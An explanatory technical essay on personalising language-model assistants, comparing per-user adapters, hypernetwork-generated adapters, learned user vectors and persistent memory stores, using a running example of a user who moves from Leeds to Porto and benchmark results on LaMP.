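*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues at Google, September 2026) adapts the idea to mobile phones. Training an adapter on a phone isn't feasible, because training needs far more memory than answering does and a high-end phone has 12 to 16 gigabytes for everything it runs. A hypernetwork generates the adapter using only forward passes, the same kind of computation the phone already performs to answer a question.

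Profile-to-PEFT relies on a separate embedding model, which would take up more space on a phone. Google's version reuses the language model already there, adding a small LoRA adapter that turns it into an encoder of users. Its input is the person's own examples, given as pairs of requests and desired responses, so no one has to write a summary first. Google first trained the encoder to place different users far apart, then trained the whole system with two separate batches from each user, one to generate the user's adapter and one to test it. It also trained the system to match a model that had the user's examples in its prompt, which helped considerably.

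After the encoder, a group of small networks produces the matrices, one network for each A or B. Each network compresses the user's embedding into a short list of coefficients, then expands that list into a matrix. Augenstein and his co-authors suggest that training produces a set of basic matrices and that the coefficients determine how to mix them into each user's adapter. Once the phone has generated the adapter, it can delete the hypernetwork.

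Augenstein and colleagues describe a narrower purpose for the method than the 2024 case does, and their account is more convincing. They recommend generated adapters for a person's lasting traits, such as a habit of writing to friends in a regional dialect and to colleagues in formal English. They explicitly don't recommend them for details that matter only to one request, such as those of a party invitation. They would leave the prompt free for such details and use retrieval to supply them.

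### Eight vectors in place of an adapter

*Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026), by a team including Microsoft researchers, drops per-user matrices. It represents each person by eight vectors of 4,096 numbers and places them before the question as if they were eight extra tokens. The vectors don't correspond to words, and the system learns their values by gradient descent. They total 32,768 numbers per person, half as many as a rank-8 adapter uses for a single matrix. One LoRA adapter, shared by all users, enables the model to respond to these vectors.

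These eight vectors hold lasting preferences. A second set of eight, computed afresh for each question and added to the first, draws on the person's past records. For each record j, the system stores a vector made by averaging the vectors of its tokens. A small network compares that with the question and outputs a relevance score sⱼ, which the system then lowers according to age:

s̃ⱼ = sⱼ − λₜ log(1 + Δtⱼ) − λₒ log(1 + Δπⱼ).

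Δtⱼ is the time since the record, Δπⱼ is its distance back in the sequence, and training sets the two λ values. The system exponentiates the scores, scales them into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the records. The time term therefore multiplies a record's weight by (1 + Δtⱼ)^(−λₜ). If λₜ were 0.5, a record 99 time units old would count a tenth as much as a new one with the same relevance.

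This gives the approach a built-in preference for recent evidence, which neither kind of adapter had. It also makes updates small, since the system can adjust Maya's eight vectors to new interactions without changing anything shared. Someone with a history but no trained vectors can use the second set immediately, while someone with no history gets the general model.

Despite the title, the second set works much like retrieval. The system stores one user's records, compares each with the question and passes a weighted blend to the model. Because the blend, unlike retrieved text, isn't readable, Maya can't check what the model received for mistakes.

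### Too little data, and data that goes out of date

The common objection to training on one person is that one person produces little data. Tan, Zeng and colleagues chose the 100 people with the longest histories for each task, and even so the average film tagger had about 56 past items. The tags were about two tokens long and the loss counts only the outputs, so the training signal was roughly 110 tokens on average. A rank-8 adapter has 65,536 adjustable numbers for one matrix, so it can overfit by memorising the 56 items without learning the habit that would predict the next one. The risk is far greater for someone who signed up last week.

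It helps to start from a model that already does the task and to keep the adapter's rank low. Another approach is to draw on what was learned from other users. *Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang) lets users share pieces of their adapters, from which a new user's system selects and assembles its own. Hypernetworks draw on other users more fully. One of them, Profile-to-PEFT, is scored during training on what people did after their profiles ended, so memorising a profile does not improve its score.

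If a generated adapter is a mixture of patterns learned from other users, it will fit someone whose habits lie outside that mixture poorly. Augenstein and colleagues acknowledge this and expect only individual training to help such a person much. Profile-to-PEFT performed reasonably well on users its designers had chosen for being unlike the training population, but those users came from the same datasets and did the same tasks, so they were only mildly unusual. New users with unusual habits remain the hard case because they have too little data to train their own adapters and too little in common with others for a generated one to fit well.

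Another objection is that the training loss rewards the model for matching the user's words, including the careless ones. *MIRROR* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning on personal writing picks up style and sentence structure but makes the text less professional, and that it can erode other abilities. Maya wants drafts that sound like her, but she would not want them to repeat her vaguest replies.

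The Baidu team's answer is a form of self-distillation, used here for a purpose other than protecting old facts. One model acts as both student and teacher. The student is given the user's history and the request, and writes a draft. The teacher is also given what the user really wrote, and produces its own probabilities for the next token at each point in the draft. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the user's real text influences the model's choices without becoming a text to copy. This addresses the complaint but gives up the original idea of training the user into the weights. The weights are the same for all users, the history stays in the prompt, and training improves the model's skill at using it.

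The most important objection for Maya is that people change. One PEFT Per User trains a person's entire history into the adapter, and its paper lists shifting or conflicting interests as an unsolved limitation. Training gives the March email with the Leeds address as much weight as the one from June. Proponents have better replies than they did in 2024. A hypernetwork can generate a new adapter whenever the profile changes, the eight-vector method favours recent records, and Gwern's continual updates would keep adjusting the weights as the person changes. But regenerating the adapter only helps if the profile is up to date. Something has to notice that Maya has moved and correct the text, and the model could then simply read the corrected text.

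### What an adapter would learn about Maya

Suppose Maya's phone has trained or generated an adapter from two years of her sent email. The adapter would probably capture much of her style, because hundreds of her replies have similar openings, length and bluntness, and gradient descent learns repeated patterns like these well. She could ask for a message to the restaurant and get something close to what she would have written.

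Training is less certain to work for her diet. If she has mentioned it in a dozen bookings, training would make the model more likely to write "vegetarian" in a booking email, but whether this would carry over to recommending a restaurant is an open question. One PEFT Per User and Profile-to-PEFT were both developed on data where each person does only one kind of task, and both papers list this as a limitation.

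Her address is the fact least suited to training into the weights. An adapter has ample room for one street name, but she rarely writes her address, and usually only when someone has asked for it. Training on those emails teaches the model to give the address when asked, but teaches it little about using the address to choose between restaurants. In the experiments on changed facts, weights trained on a new answer could also go on confirming the old one, and here the model learned the old address from two years of email. If it suggests a restaurant in Leeds, the suggestion doesn't show which number in the adapter to correct.

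A hypernetwork would do no better with the address. The profile has to mention it, and then the embedding, which compresses the whole profile into one list of numbers, has to preserve it exactly. The eight-vector method loses word order because it averages the vectors of a record's tokens before the model has processed them in context. "I moved from Leeds to Porto" and "I moved from Porto to Leeds" have the same average.

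Work on these methods has not tested any of this directly. It covers film tags, product ratings, headlines, reviews and posts, but not a user's current address. Still, the division Augenstein and colleagues propose looks right. A user's address takes about a dozen tokens in a prompt, where the model can use it flexibly and she can change it in seconds. Her writing style would take many examples to show, and it changes slowly enough for the weights to stay current.

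### What today's assistants keep

As of December 2026, no widely used assistant appears to keep separate weights for each user. This is an inference from companies' descriptions of their systems, which are incomplete but agree with one another. In February 2024 the developer Simon Willison (2024) got ChatGPT to print its hidden instructions and found that its memory was a tool for writing text, which then appeared in the context of later conversations. In the system OpenAI introduced in June 2026, a background process reads across many chats and revises what it has gathered over time, but the product is still context for the model, with a summary that users can read and correct. Besides past chats and custom instructions, ChatGPT's memory may draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page, and all of these sources are outside the model.

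Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that Anthropic's Claude inserts notes at the start of a conversation, and that its coding tool, Claude Code, takes notes on users' preferences and feedback. The startup, First Person Labs, then seven months old, thinks models can become more personal than this.

Researchers at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Baidu contributed to the work above, so the large companies know about per-user weights. But Augenstein and colleagues say their method needs more before it is ready for production, including privacy protection for the people whose data trains the hypernetwork. Lai and colleagues say the cost of separate parameters for each user holds back deployment. For now, when Maya tells ChatGPT that she lives in Porto, the system records it as text.

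## The case for a persistent memory of each user

Supporters of persistent user memory think text is the right place for that fact, not a stopgap until per-user weights become practical. They mostly argue the case in pieces, each stressing the part that their own system handles well. Put together, it rests on four premises about user-specific knowledge:

1. It belongs to one person. "I live in Porto" is true of Maya and false of almost everyone else who uses the assistant.
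2. It arrives in small pieces, often as an aside in a conversation about something else.
3. It changes often, and the user rarely announces the change.
4. It must not reach other people.

If all four conditions hold, this knowledge needs a separate store for each person. The store has to accept a single sentence, let software replace that sentence later, and be inaccessible to everyone else.

Shared documents don't meet the first requirement, because the collection is the same for every user. Domain fine-tuning meets none of the four. Everyone uses the same weights, so training can't limit a fact to one customer. A single remark is very little to train on (Davidson and colleagues used ten paraphrases of each fact), and their models could still confirm an old answer after learning the new one. The model may also reveal anything stored in shared weights to other users. A per-user store that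 the system can rewrite meets all four requirements. Software can add a line about Maya in January, replace it in May, and retrieve it only when Maya is asking.

The premise about small pieces comes mainly from research on preferences. In *PERMA*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that preferences emerge gradually, over many conversations full of unrelated talk. They criticize earlier tests of memory for having users recite what they like. Their own test uses conversations with ten invented users, in which 808 events reveal 2,166 details of preference. In one, a user asks for the week's biggest conference, hears that more than 10,000 people are attending, and decides that something low-key would be better. Language models wrote these conversations to fit the pattern, so the conversations illustrate the premise but can't confirm it.

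Niksarli and Baheti (2026), in *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents*, argue for a persistent memory that tracks changes in what users say about themselves and keeps those records private. For example, a user might say in January that they take no medication, then mention a new prescription in March. They object to hosted memory services such as Mem0 and Zep because these receive users' conversations and so hold a record that the user doesn't control. They would keep the store on the user's or developer's own machine. However, their prototype used a cloud database, an Amazon embedding model and Anthropic's Claude, so the text still went to outside companies. A store on a user's laptop keeps their records private only if the models that read them run there too.

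Dai, Deng and colleagues (2026) add in *RecMem* that methods storing memory in a model's weights need retraining or changes to the architecture to incorporate new information, and so are poorly suited to a continuous stream of conversations.

Many of these advocates have a commercial interest in persistent memory. OpenAI wants users to stay with ChatGPT, and Mem0 and Zep charge for memory. Three of the researchers behind *PERMA* work at MemTensor, a Shanghai company that develops memory software, and some of Dai's co-authors work at Huawei, which rents out cloud computing. The premises about ownership and privacy don't depend on vendors' claims. The other two are empirical claims about how people use assistants, and much of their support comes from synthetic conversations and companies' accounts of their own products.

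The case against per-user adapters also rests on those two claims, because an adapter can belong to one person and stay on that person's device. The case is therefore weakest for Maya's writing style, which changes slowly and doesn't come in sentence-sized pieces. Custom instructions, which Maya writes and updates herself, also satisfy all four premises. So the argument is stronger for a per-user store than for software that writes the store for her.

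### From a conversation to a record

Suppose that in late April Maya asks the assistant to explain a clause in a Portuguese rental contract and mentions that she gets the keys to the flat in Bonfim on the 10th. The assistant doesn't need that detail to answer her question, but a memory system has to notice and save it.

Many systems instruct a language model to list the facts worth keeping from each exchange. Here the model might return "Maya gets the keys to a flat in Bonfim, Porto, on 10 May". The record includes the city, which comes from the contract, and the full date, because "the 10th" would be unclear to someone reading it in September. OpenAI gives a similar example, a note that the user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday, which is wrong once that Saturday has passed.

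Memory systems store records in different forms. As Dai and colleagues describe them, Mem0 extracts short, separate facts. Zep builds a knowledge graph from triples such as (Maya, lives in, Porto) and attaches times to them. A-Mem keeps linked notes, and a new note can change the contents of its neighbours. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) explains that a graph can show how one record led to another, while an index of embeddings can find the record most similar to a question but can't show that connection. If Maya asks who might know a good dentist in Porto, a graph lets the software go from the city to the people she has mentioned there, even if no record about them mentions dentists.

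Choosing how much text to process at once involves the same trade-offs as choosing chunk length in document retrieval. A single message such as "yes, the second one" can't be understood when stored alone. RecMem, the system Dai and his co-authors built, treats one user message and its reply as a unit. Niksarli and Baheti index only what the user says, reasoning that an assistant can regenerate its own words. Their system therefore can't answer questions such as "which restaurant did you suggest last week?"

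Most memory systems run a language model over every exchange, even trivial ones like "thanks, that's great". RecMem first stores each exchange with an embedding, which takes little compute, and counts the stored exchanges whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7. A language model summarises the group and extracts facts from it only if there are five or more. Both thresholds are the recommended settings for casual conversation. This method cut the tokens used to build the memory by up to 87% compared with three other systems.

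That rule works for hobbies, which people discuss repeatedly, but it works badly for Maya's move because she may mention the keys only once. Her remark would stay among the raw exchanges, where a search could still find it, but the older extracted fact "lives in Leeds" would stay unchanged. RecMem does merge a new exchange directly into an existing summary if the two are similar enough, so it would handle her move better if she had often talked to the assistant about her housing.

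Automatic writing can also reinforce its own mistakes. Du writes the update of a store M as

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ),

where xₜ is what the user typed, aₜ is what the assistant did, oₜ is what came back from the environment, such as a search result, and rₜ is any signal of success. The assistant's own action is one of the inputs. If the store has Leeds as Maya's home, the assistant suggests restaurants in Leeds, and the next round of extraction could record an interest in Leeds restaurants. Du warns that one bad write can affect the store for many steps afterwards.

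### Merging and replacing

A new fact often repeats, refines or contradicts one already in the store. RecMem fetches the stored facts closest to the new material and gives both to a language model, with instructions to drop what is already stored and update what has changed.

Merging can produce knowledge that the user never stated. In Du's example, a user corrects the format of a date on three separate days, and the system turns the corrections into one preference for writing the day first. If Maya asks for a shorter draft three times, the same step could produce "prefers short emails". Du adds that most systems do this only when a specific prompt or rule triggers it.

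Repeated merging also loses details. An agent that handles 50 exchanges a day and keeps condensing older ones into a running summary may have compressed the first day's exchanges three times after a week. Du gives the example of an instruction never to call the production database directly, which might survive one round of compression but be gone by the third. For Maya, the lost detail could be an allergy she mentioned once. Du recommends keeping the raw records as well as the summary. RecMem does this and rereads the raw exchanges to recover details that a summary left out.

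Contradictions between old and new facts are harder to handle. In a plain vector store, an update overwrites the old embedding, which loses the old fact. Niksarli and Baheti think this is wrong for a personal assistant, since someone might reasonably ask what medication they took in January as well as what they take now. Their system keeps every version of a fact and marks one as current.

Either way, some component has to recognise that two sentences concern the same thing. "Lives in Leeds" and "gets the keys to a flat in Bonfim" share hardly any words, and the newer one doesn't mention leaving Leeds, so Maya could be renting the flat for the summer. If she has moved, a system that waits for more evidence will give her the wrong city in the meantime, but one that updates immediately will sometimes erase a correct address. In Niksarli and Baheti's design, Claude decides by calling either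 a tool that saves a new memory or one that updates an existing memory. If it saves a new one, both addresses count as current.

### Searching by meaning and by date

Suppose it is September and Maya asks where to eat near home tonight. Three records in her store are relevant. The similarity scores are invented, but the problem is common.

| Record | Similarity to her question | True from | True until |
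|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Leeds, close to the station | 0.82 | 14 January | 10 May |
| Moved to a flat in Bonfim, Porto | 0.74 | 10 May | still true |
| Is vegetarian | 0.70 | September, two years ago | still true |

The Leeds record scores highest because, like her question, it is about living close to somewhere, while the Porto record is about moving. An embedding captures what a sentence is about, but not whether it is still true. A plain search that returns one record therefore returns the Leeds record. If it returns two, the model gets two different cities and nothing about her diet, because the outdated Leeds record has taken the diet record's place.

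A date filter fixes both problems. Before ranking, the software keeps only the records for which

true from ≤ tonight < true until,

and treats "still true" as having no upper limit. The Leeds record drops out, even though it has the best score. The two records returned are now the flat in Bonfim and the vegetarian diet, which together are enough to search for a restaurant.

A simpler idea is to favour recent records, as the eight-vector method does. Suppose the software halves a record's score for every six months of age. The Leeds record is eight months old and falls to 0.82 × 0.40 = 0.33. The Porto record is four months old and falls to 0.74 × 0.63 = 0.47, so it ranks above the Leeds record. But the record of Maya's diet is two years old and falls to 0.70 × 0.06 = 0.04, so any recent remark about food would outrank it. Age is a poor guide to whether a fact still holds, since a diet can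 last for decades and "I'm at the airport" is out of date within hours.

The filter depends on the end date in the Leeds record. A person or the software had to enter that date, 10 May, and the software could do so only after detecting that the move to Porto ended the stay in Leeds.

Retrieval also depends on the search query, and Du points out that a user's message is often a poor one. Someone who asks "Why did that crash?" needs a crash log from two sessions ago, which may not resemble the question at all. Some systems first have a language model rewrite the message, perhaps as several queries. Maya's message could become "home address" and "dietary restrictions". This would help find the record of her diet, but the Leeds record also matches "home address" well, so the software would still need the dates.

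### When a fact was true and when the system stored it

Maya moved on 10 May, but suppose she first mentions it to the assistant on 2 June. A record with one pair of dates can't express both. Database designers call a store bitemporal if it keeps valid time, the period when a fact was true, separately from transaction time, the period during which the database held that version as its latest word. A full bitemporal store would contain three rows after 2 June:

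| Record | True from | True until | Stored from | Replaced on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Leeds | 14 January | open | 14 January | 2 June |
| Lives in Leeds | 14 January | 10 May | 2 June | not replaced |
| Lives in Porto | 10 May | open | 2 June | not replaced |

Suppose the assistant recommended a restaurant in Leeds on 20 May, and Maya wants to find out why. Software can look up her address on 20 May using the store as it stood that day. Only the top row satisfies both conditions, so the answer is Leeds. The same lookup in today's store returns Porto. The search therefore worked properly on 20 May, but the store did not yet contain Porto. If it had, the search would be at fault, and the repair would be different.

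Niksarli and Baheti implement a lighter version of this. Each memory has a permanent identity, linked to a node for each version of its content. Only the latest version is labelled as current, and one index covers only these latest versions, so ordinary questions never retrieve replaced ones. A second index covers the whole history, for questions such as what Maya said about her diet last spring.

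Their version takes two shortcuts. It usually treats a fact as true from the date of the conversation that mentioned it, so it would date Maya's move to 2 June. By their description, an update also closes the old version's transaction time but leaves its valid time open, as in the top row of the table, so a historical search that checks only valid time would still let the Leeds address through. The historical search also picks the 100 nearest versions before it applies any dates. In a small test, this made it worse than ordinary search on questions about time, which they attribute to old versions filling the list.

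Each time Claude writes a memory, the software also finds the five most similar current memories and links the new one to any with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. Following a link often takes less work than running a new search.

### Which records reach the model

A model can use stored records only once software puts them in the prompt, and a system doesn't have to search for all of them. MemGPT, a 2023 design, borrows from the way an operating system moves data between fast memory and disk. In Du's account, the context window serves as the fast memory, backed by a searchable database of past conversations and an archive indexed by embeddings. The model moves information between these tiers by calling tools, including one that adds a line to the section that stays in the prompt and another that searches the archive.

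For Maya, a good division would keep her diet and current city in the prompt permanently and leave her old landlord's phone number in the archive. The two facts that affect the most answers would then be available regardless of similarity scores. But the model has to file things sensibly, and Du notes that this depends on how well it follows instructions and how clearly the developer has described the tools. Niksarli and Baheti point out that MemGPT's archive is not organised by time, and suggest that MemGPT could run on top of a dated store like theirs.

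Developers can instead use fixed rules, such as "return the ten closest records" or "delete anything older than a year". These are predictable and easy to debug, but the age rule would delete the record of Maya's diet. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train the model to store, retrieve, update and discard records. Du reports that models trained this way have found non-obvious strategies, such as summarising before the context is full, but that they need a lot of training.

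### How ChatGPT's memory changed

OpenAI has tried many of these options for ChatGPT's memory since launching it in April 2024. In the first version, called saved memories, the model wrote notes only during a conversation, and usually only after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". It probably wouldn't have saved Maya's remark about the keys. OpenAI now compares this version to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The notes also tended to go out of date.

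In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT refer to past chats as well as its list of saved memories, using a background process it calls dreaming. Because dreaming runs outside any one conversation, it can combine remarks made months apart, and users don't have to ask ChatGPT to remember something. Dreaming supplemented saved memories for a year, and OpenAI acknowledges that it was never good enough to be used without them.

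The current system, Dreaming V3, started rolling out in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, it replaces the list of separate facts with a prose profile, under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. Users can correct an item or tell ChatGPT not to mention it again. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes a companion feature that shows which information ChatGPT used to personalise an answer. If Maya got a suggestion in Leeds, she could trace it to a line in her profile and correct it, which a per-user adapter would not allow.

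A prose profile has no separate field for end dates, so the wording has to show whether a fact is still current. After a trip, the background process changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This works well for facts with a natural end, such as a holiday. Maya's address in Leeds had no end date, so the process can revise it only if she said something that indicates she moved.

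OpenAI evaluates memory against three goals. The first is to carry useful context forward. In OpenAI's example, an underwater photographer asks what to buy so that the flash exposes automatically with "my photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT returns a long guide to several makes of camera, and the user has to check which parts fit together. With memory, it names one trigger for the user's camera and housing, and warns that the trigger won't control both of the user's flash models automatically. The second goal is to follow preferences, including instructions such as "don't bring up Stan again". The third is to stay current as time passes.

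The Decoder reports that success at recalling facts rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% in 2024 to 71.3% in 2026, and the score for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026.

These are big improvements, and they fit what OpenAI changed. But OpenAI wrote the tests, and it didn't state in its announcement how many questions they contain or whether the same language model answered them each year. A better model would make better use of the same notes, so some of the gain may not come from changes to memory. Even the newest system fails about a quarter of the prompts in which the passage of time matters, such as Maya's request for dinner.

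Anthropic also uses the word dreaming. It launched a feature called Dreams on 6 May 2026, according to Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems. The feature is part of Managed Agents, a platform on which developers run long-lived agents. It also uses a background process to read transcripts of past sessions and write a consolidated memory for the next one. An article from the note-taking service Glasp says that people can open and audit the files Anthropic's process writes, while ChatGPT's users see only a summary of what the system holds. The comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic's feature is for developers and ChatGPT is for the general public. Claude's chat product works more simply, using the inserted notes described earlier. Google's Gemini app has drawn on users' past chats since 2025.

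### Is memory only RAG with another index?

Memory systems mostly read their stores the same way RAG does, so sceptics can accept all of this and still deny that memory is a separate approach. Dai and colleagues accept the point about reading, but say the difficulty is in building and updating the store while conversations keep arriving.

Maya's request is a useful test because plain RAG might pass it. Suppose the software saves only her raw messages and their dates. A search returns the January message about living in Leeds and the April one about the keys in Bonfim. Given both dates, a good model could work out that she has probably moved. For every question about her home, the search would have to find both messages and the model would have to work this out again, but the answer would be right.

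Writing to memory helps more when the evidence is scattered. Niksarli and Baheti found that their system mostly failed on questions such as how many times a user had been to a farmers' market, because no single message contains the total and a search returns only the closest few. They suggest updating a running count as each conversation comes in. Preferences can be scattered too. If Maya has turned down loud restaurants in a dozen conversations over a year, a search for "dinner tonight" might return only two of them, which would look like chance. A process that reads all twelve can record that she prefers quiet places.

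Persistent memory can also help a model follow a user's instructions. If Maya asks the assistant never to bring up Stan, and later asks whom to invite to dinner, a search of her raw messages will find plenty about Stan but may well miss the instruction, which isn't about dinner. A system that writes its own memory can move the instruction to a place the model always reads, or delete the records about Stan.

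A memory that stores summaries can replace accurate evidence with a mistaken summary, whereas an index of raw messages keeps the user's own words. RecMem searches both its extracted facts and the original exchanges. Liu and colleagues report that memory systems which link related conversations identify preferences more precisely and with fewer tokens than a search of raw dialogue, but still lose track of them over long periods and across topics.

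Some persistent memory needs no retrieval. A 600-word profile of a user takes up roughly 800 tokens, or 0.08% of a million-token context window, so software can include all of it in every prompt. Because the software doesn't embed or rank anything, the Leeds address can't outscore the Porto one. The writer of the profile is still responsible for making it correct.

Personalisation depends more on having a per-user store than on retrieving from it. A user's diet and address would fit in two lines that the model reads every time. Search becomes necessary for the hundreds of smaller details that nobody would put in a short profile, such as the name of a restaurant the user liked in June.

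## Which route produces better personalised output

Developers can build a search index, a profile summary or an adapter from the same person's records, so researchers can compare the routes directly. They give each route the same history, have the model predict what the person went on to write or choose, and measure how close it came. Most of this research uses LaMP (Language Model Personalization), a benchmark from 2024.

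### What LaMP tests

Each LaMP question comes with one person's past records for a single task, and the model has to predict what that person did in a new case.

| Task | Records in the history | What the model produces | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation identification | The person's own papers | Which of two papers the person cites in a new one | Accuracy |
| Film tagging | Film descriptions and the tags the person chose | One of 15 tags | Accuracy, F1 |
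| Product rating | Reviews and their scores | A score from 1 to 5 for a new review | MAE, RMSE |
| News headlines | Articles and headlines | A headline | ROUGE |
| Scholarly titles | Abstracts and titles | A title | ROUGE |
| Email subjects | Emails and subject lines | A subject line | ROUGE |
| Tweet paraphrasing | Tweets | A text reworded as the person's tweet | ROUGE |

Several studies also use news categorisation, in which the model sorts an article into one of 15 categories as its writer did.

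Accuracy is the share of answers that match the person's. The F1 score combines the share of the model's uses of a tag that are correct with the share of true cases of that tag that it finds. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the predicted and real ratings, so guesses of 4 and 2 for real ratings of 5 and 2 give 0.5. Root mean square error (RMSE) gives more weight to large errors. Lower values are better for both MAE and RMSE.

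ROUGE compares the model's wording with the person's. Suppose Maya gave an email the subject "Order 4471 late again" and the model proposes "Late delivery of order 4471". The three matching words make up 3/5 of the model's words and 3/4 of hers. ROUGE-1 combines the two fractions as 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75) = 0.67. ROUGE-L counts only the longest sequence of shared words in the same order, which here is "order 4471", and gives 0.44. Most readers would accept either subject line, so a modest ROUGE score doesn't necessarily mean a bad answer.

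These tasks test habits much more than facts. That suits per-user training, because habits such as a reviewer's harsh scoring or a journalist's headline style appear across many records. But LaMP doesn't test which route best handles a change of address, or a diet that should affect a dinner suggestion. Its histories also never mix tasks as Maya's chats do, and it treats whatever the person did as the correct answer, so if Maya wrote a vague subject line, a clearer one would score lower.

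### Retrieval wins clearly on an older model

In *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Salemi and Zamani (2025) ran all seven tasks on FlanT5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model. For retrieval, they put four of the user's records in the prompt. For fine-tuning, they trained a separate LoRA adapter of rank 8, 16, 32 or 64 for each test user, with 50 passes over that user's history. No prompt or adapter used another user's data.

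On average, retrieval improved on the unpersonalised model by 14.92%, adapters by 1.07%, and the two together by 15.98%. The table shows where those gains came from, with one measure per task and adapters of rank 64.

| Task | No personalisation | Adapter | Keyword search | Best retriever | Adapter and best retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (accuracy) | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.626 | 0.672 | 0.671 |
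| Film tags (accuracy) | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.387 | 0.430 | 0.430 |
| Ratings (MAE, lower is better) | 0.308 | 0.301 | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| Headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.186 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| Scholarly titles (ROUGE-1) | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.477 | 0.480 | 0.479 |
| Email subjects (ROUGE-1) | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.412 | 0.433 | 0.437 |
| Tweets (ROUGE-1) | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.461 | 0.460 |

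The best retriever is a trained model that chooses a search method for each question, and the headline gain of 14.92% fits only this system. Across all 13 scores in the study, this retriever improved results by about 15% on average, while each fixed method (BM25 keyword search, embedding search, or taking the newest records) improved them by only 7% to 8%. BM25 did slightly worse than no personalisation on tweets and scholarly titles. About half of the headline gain therefore came from choosing well between search methods, which an ordinary RAG pipeline doesn't do.

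The gains also varied by task, with citations and email subjects improving most. Scholarly titles barely changed under any method, probably because an abstract already determines most of the words in its title, so that task is of little use for judging which route is better.

Adapters were at a disadvantage on two tasks because their training showed them the person's writing but didn't teach the task. A history of someone's papers doesn't contain past choices between two candidate citations, so Salemi and Zamani trained the citation adapters to write an abstract from a title. Afterwards the models still chose between two papers at about chance level. For tweets, they trained the adapters to complete a tweet from its opening words, though the test was to reword someone else's text.

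That doesn't explain the adapters' small gains on the other five tasks, where they trained on the right kind of example. Salemi and Zamani attribute these small gains to the shortage of data per person. Among people whose scores changed, they compared the direction of the change with the number of records in each person's history. In five of the seven tasks, adapters helped more often when histories were longer. Retrieval helped less often with longer histories, which they attribute to the difficulty of finding the right records in a larger collection.

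This analysis ignores how much each score changed, so it can't show how much data would make an adapter worthwhile. It also found that scholarly titles were an exception, as more data didn't help the adapters. In 17 of the 18 cases where performance dropped, the person was not the lead author of most of the papers in their history, so the adapter was probably learning from co-authors' writing.

Salemi and Zamani also suggest that adapters work best on private data, because FlanT5 was probably already trained on public text like the other tasks' records. Adapters did make their largest gain, about 2.4% on ROUGE-1, on the email task, which uses a restricted collection. But they cut the rating error by almost as much, 2.3%, on public reviews, so the evidence for this idea is weak.

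### Adapters win on a newer one

Tan and colleagues, who built the Profile-to-PEFT hypernetwork, found a different ranking. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a newer Alibaba model with seven billion weights, on LaMP, with news categorisation in place of email subjects, and on three longer writing tasks (abstracts, Reddit posts and product reviews). For most tasks they sampled 200 test users. The accuracy column below averages citations, news categories and film tags, and the ROUGE-L column averages six writing tasks.

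| Method | Accuracy | ROUGE-L | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.505 | 0.207 | 32 ms |
| Two retrieved records | 0.507 | 0.216 | 45 ms |
| Profile summary and two records | 0.565 | 0.214 | 67 ms |
| Full history in the prompt | 0.575 | 0.224 | 462 ms |
| One shared adapter, no user data | 0.522 | 0.214 | 31 ms |
| Adapter trained on the user | 0.568 | 0.221 | 36 ms |
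| Adapter generated by hypernetwork | 0.580 | 0.244 | 40 ms |

Trained adapters now beat retrieval by six percentage points on accuracy, and retrieval barely improves on no personalisation. The shared adapter serves as a control because it learned the tasks from other people's data and nothing about the user. It reached only 0.522, so the trained adapters' advantage did not come from task training alone.

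Weaker retrieval explains part of the reversal. Tan and colleagues gave the model two records found with BM25, while the best system on FlanT5 received four that the selector had helped to choose. The number of records matters a lot. In *Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026), another model with about seven billion parameters categorised news with 69.5% accuracy when given one retrieved record, 76.0% with three and 79.0% with twenty.

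More records would probably not have closed the gap entirely, since generated adapters stayed ahead of retrieval at every number Tan and colleagues tested from 0 to 32. Retrieval also affected the two models very differently. On citations, BM25 raised FlanT5's accuracy from 0.502 to 0.626 but lowered Qwen's from 0.519 to 0.504. Qwen's F1 score fell much further, to 0.409, which suggests that with records in the prompt it often picked the same option whatever the question. The cause looks more like a badly matched prompt than a lack of useful information in the records.

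Which route works better seems to depend greatly on the base model. Cao and colleagues, who developed the eight-vector method, trained per-user adapters on two models for the same users and the same film-tagging task. Llama 3.1 8B reached 67.9% accuracy with adapters and 59.8% with four retrieved records, while Qwen3 4B reached 42.7% with adapters and 53.9% with four records. The adapters learned more on Qwen, however, where they cut the rating error from 0.452 to 0.281.

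A third difference is the choice of tasks. News categorisation, which Salemi and Zamani did not include, accounts for nearly two thirds of the trained adapters' lead in average accuracy. The adapters scored 0.781 on it, against 0.666 for retrieval. Journalists tend to write about the same few subjects, so an adapter can do well by learning which categories a person uses most. This habit is real but easy to learn, and the result comes from only 32 test users.

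The reversal is also inconsistent within Tan and colleagues' own results. On test users chosen for being unlike the training population, retrieval scored slightly higher than trained adapters, 0.534 to 0.528. With a smaller Qwen model with three billion parameters, retrieval also scored higher on the ordinary test users, 0.499 to 0.437. Generated adapters beat trained ones in all four of these comparisons, though placing the full history in the prompt sometimes beat both.

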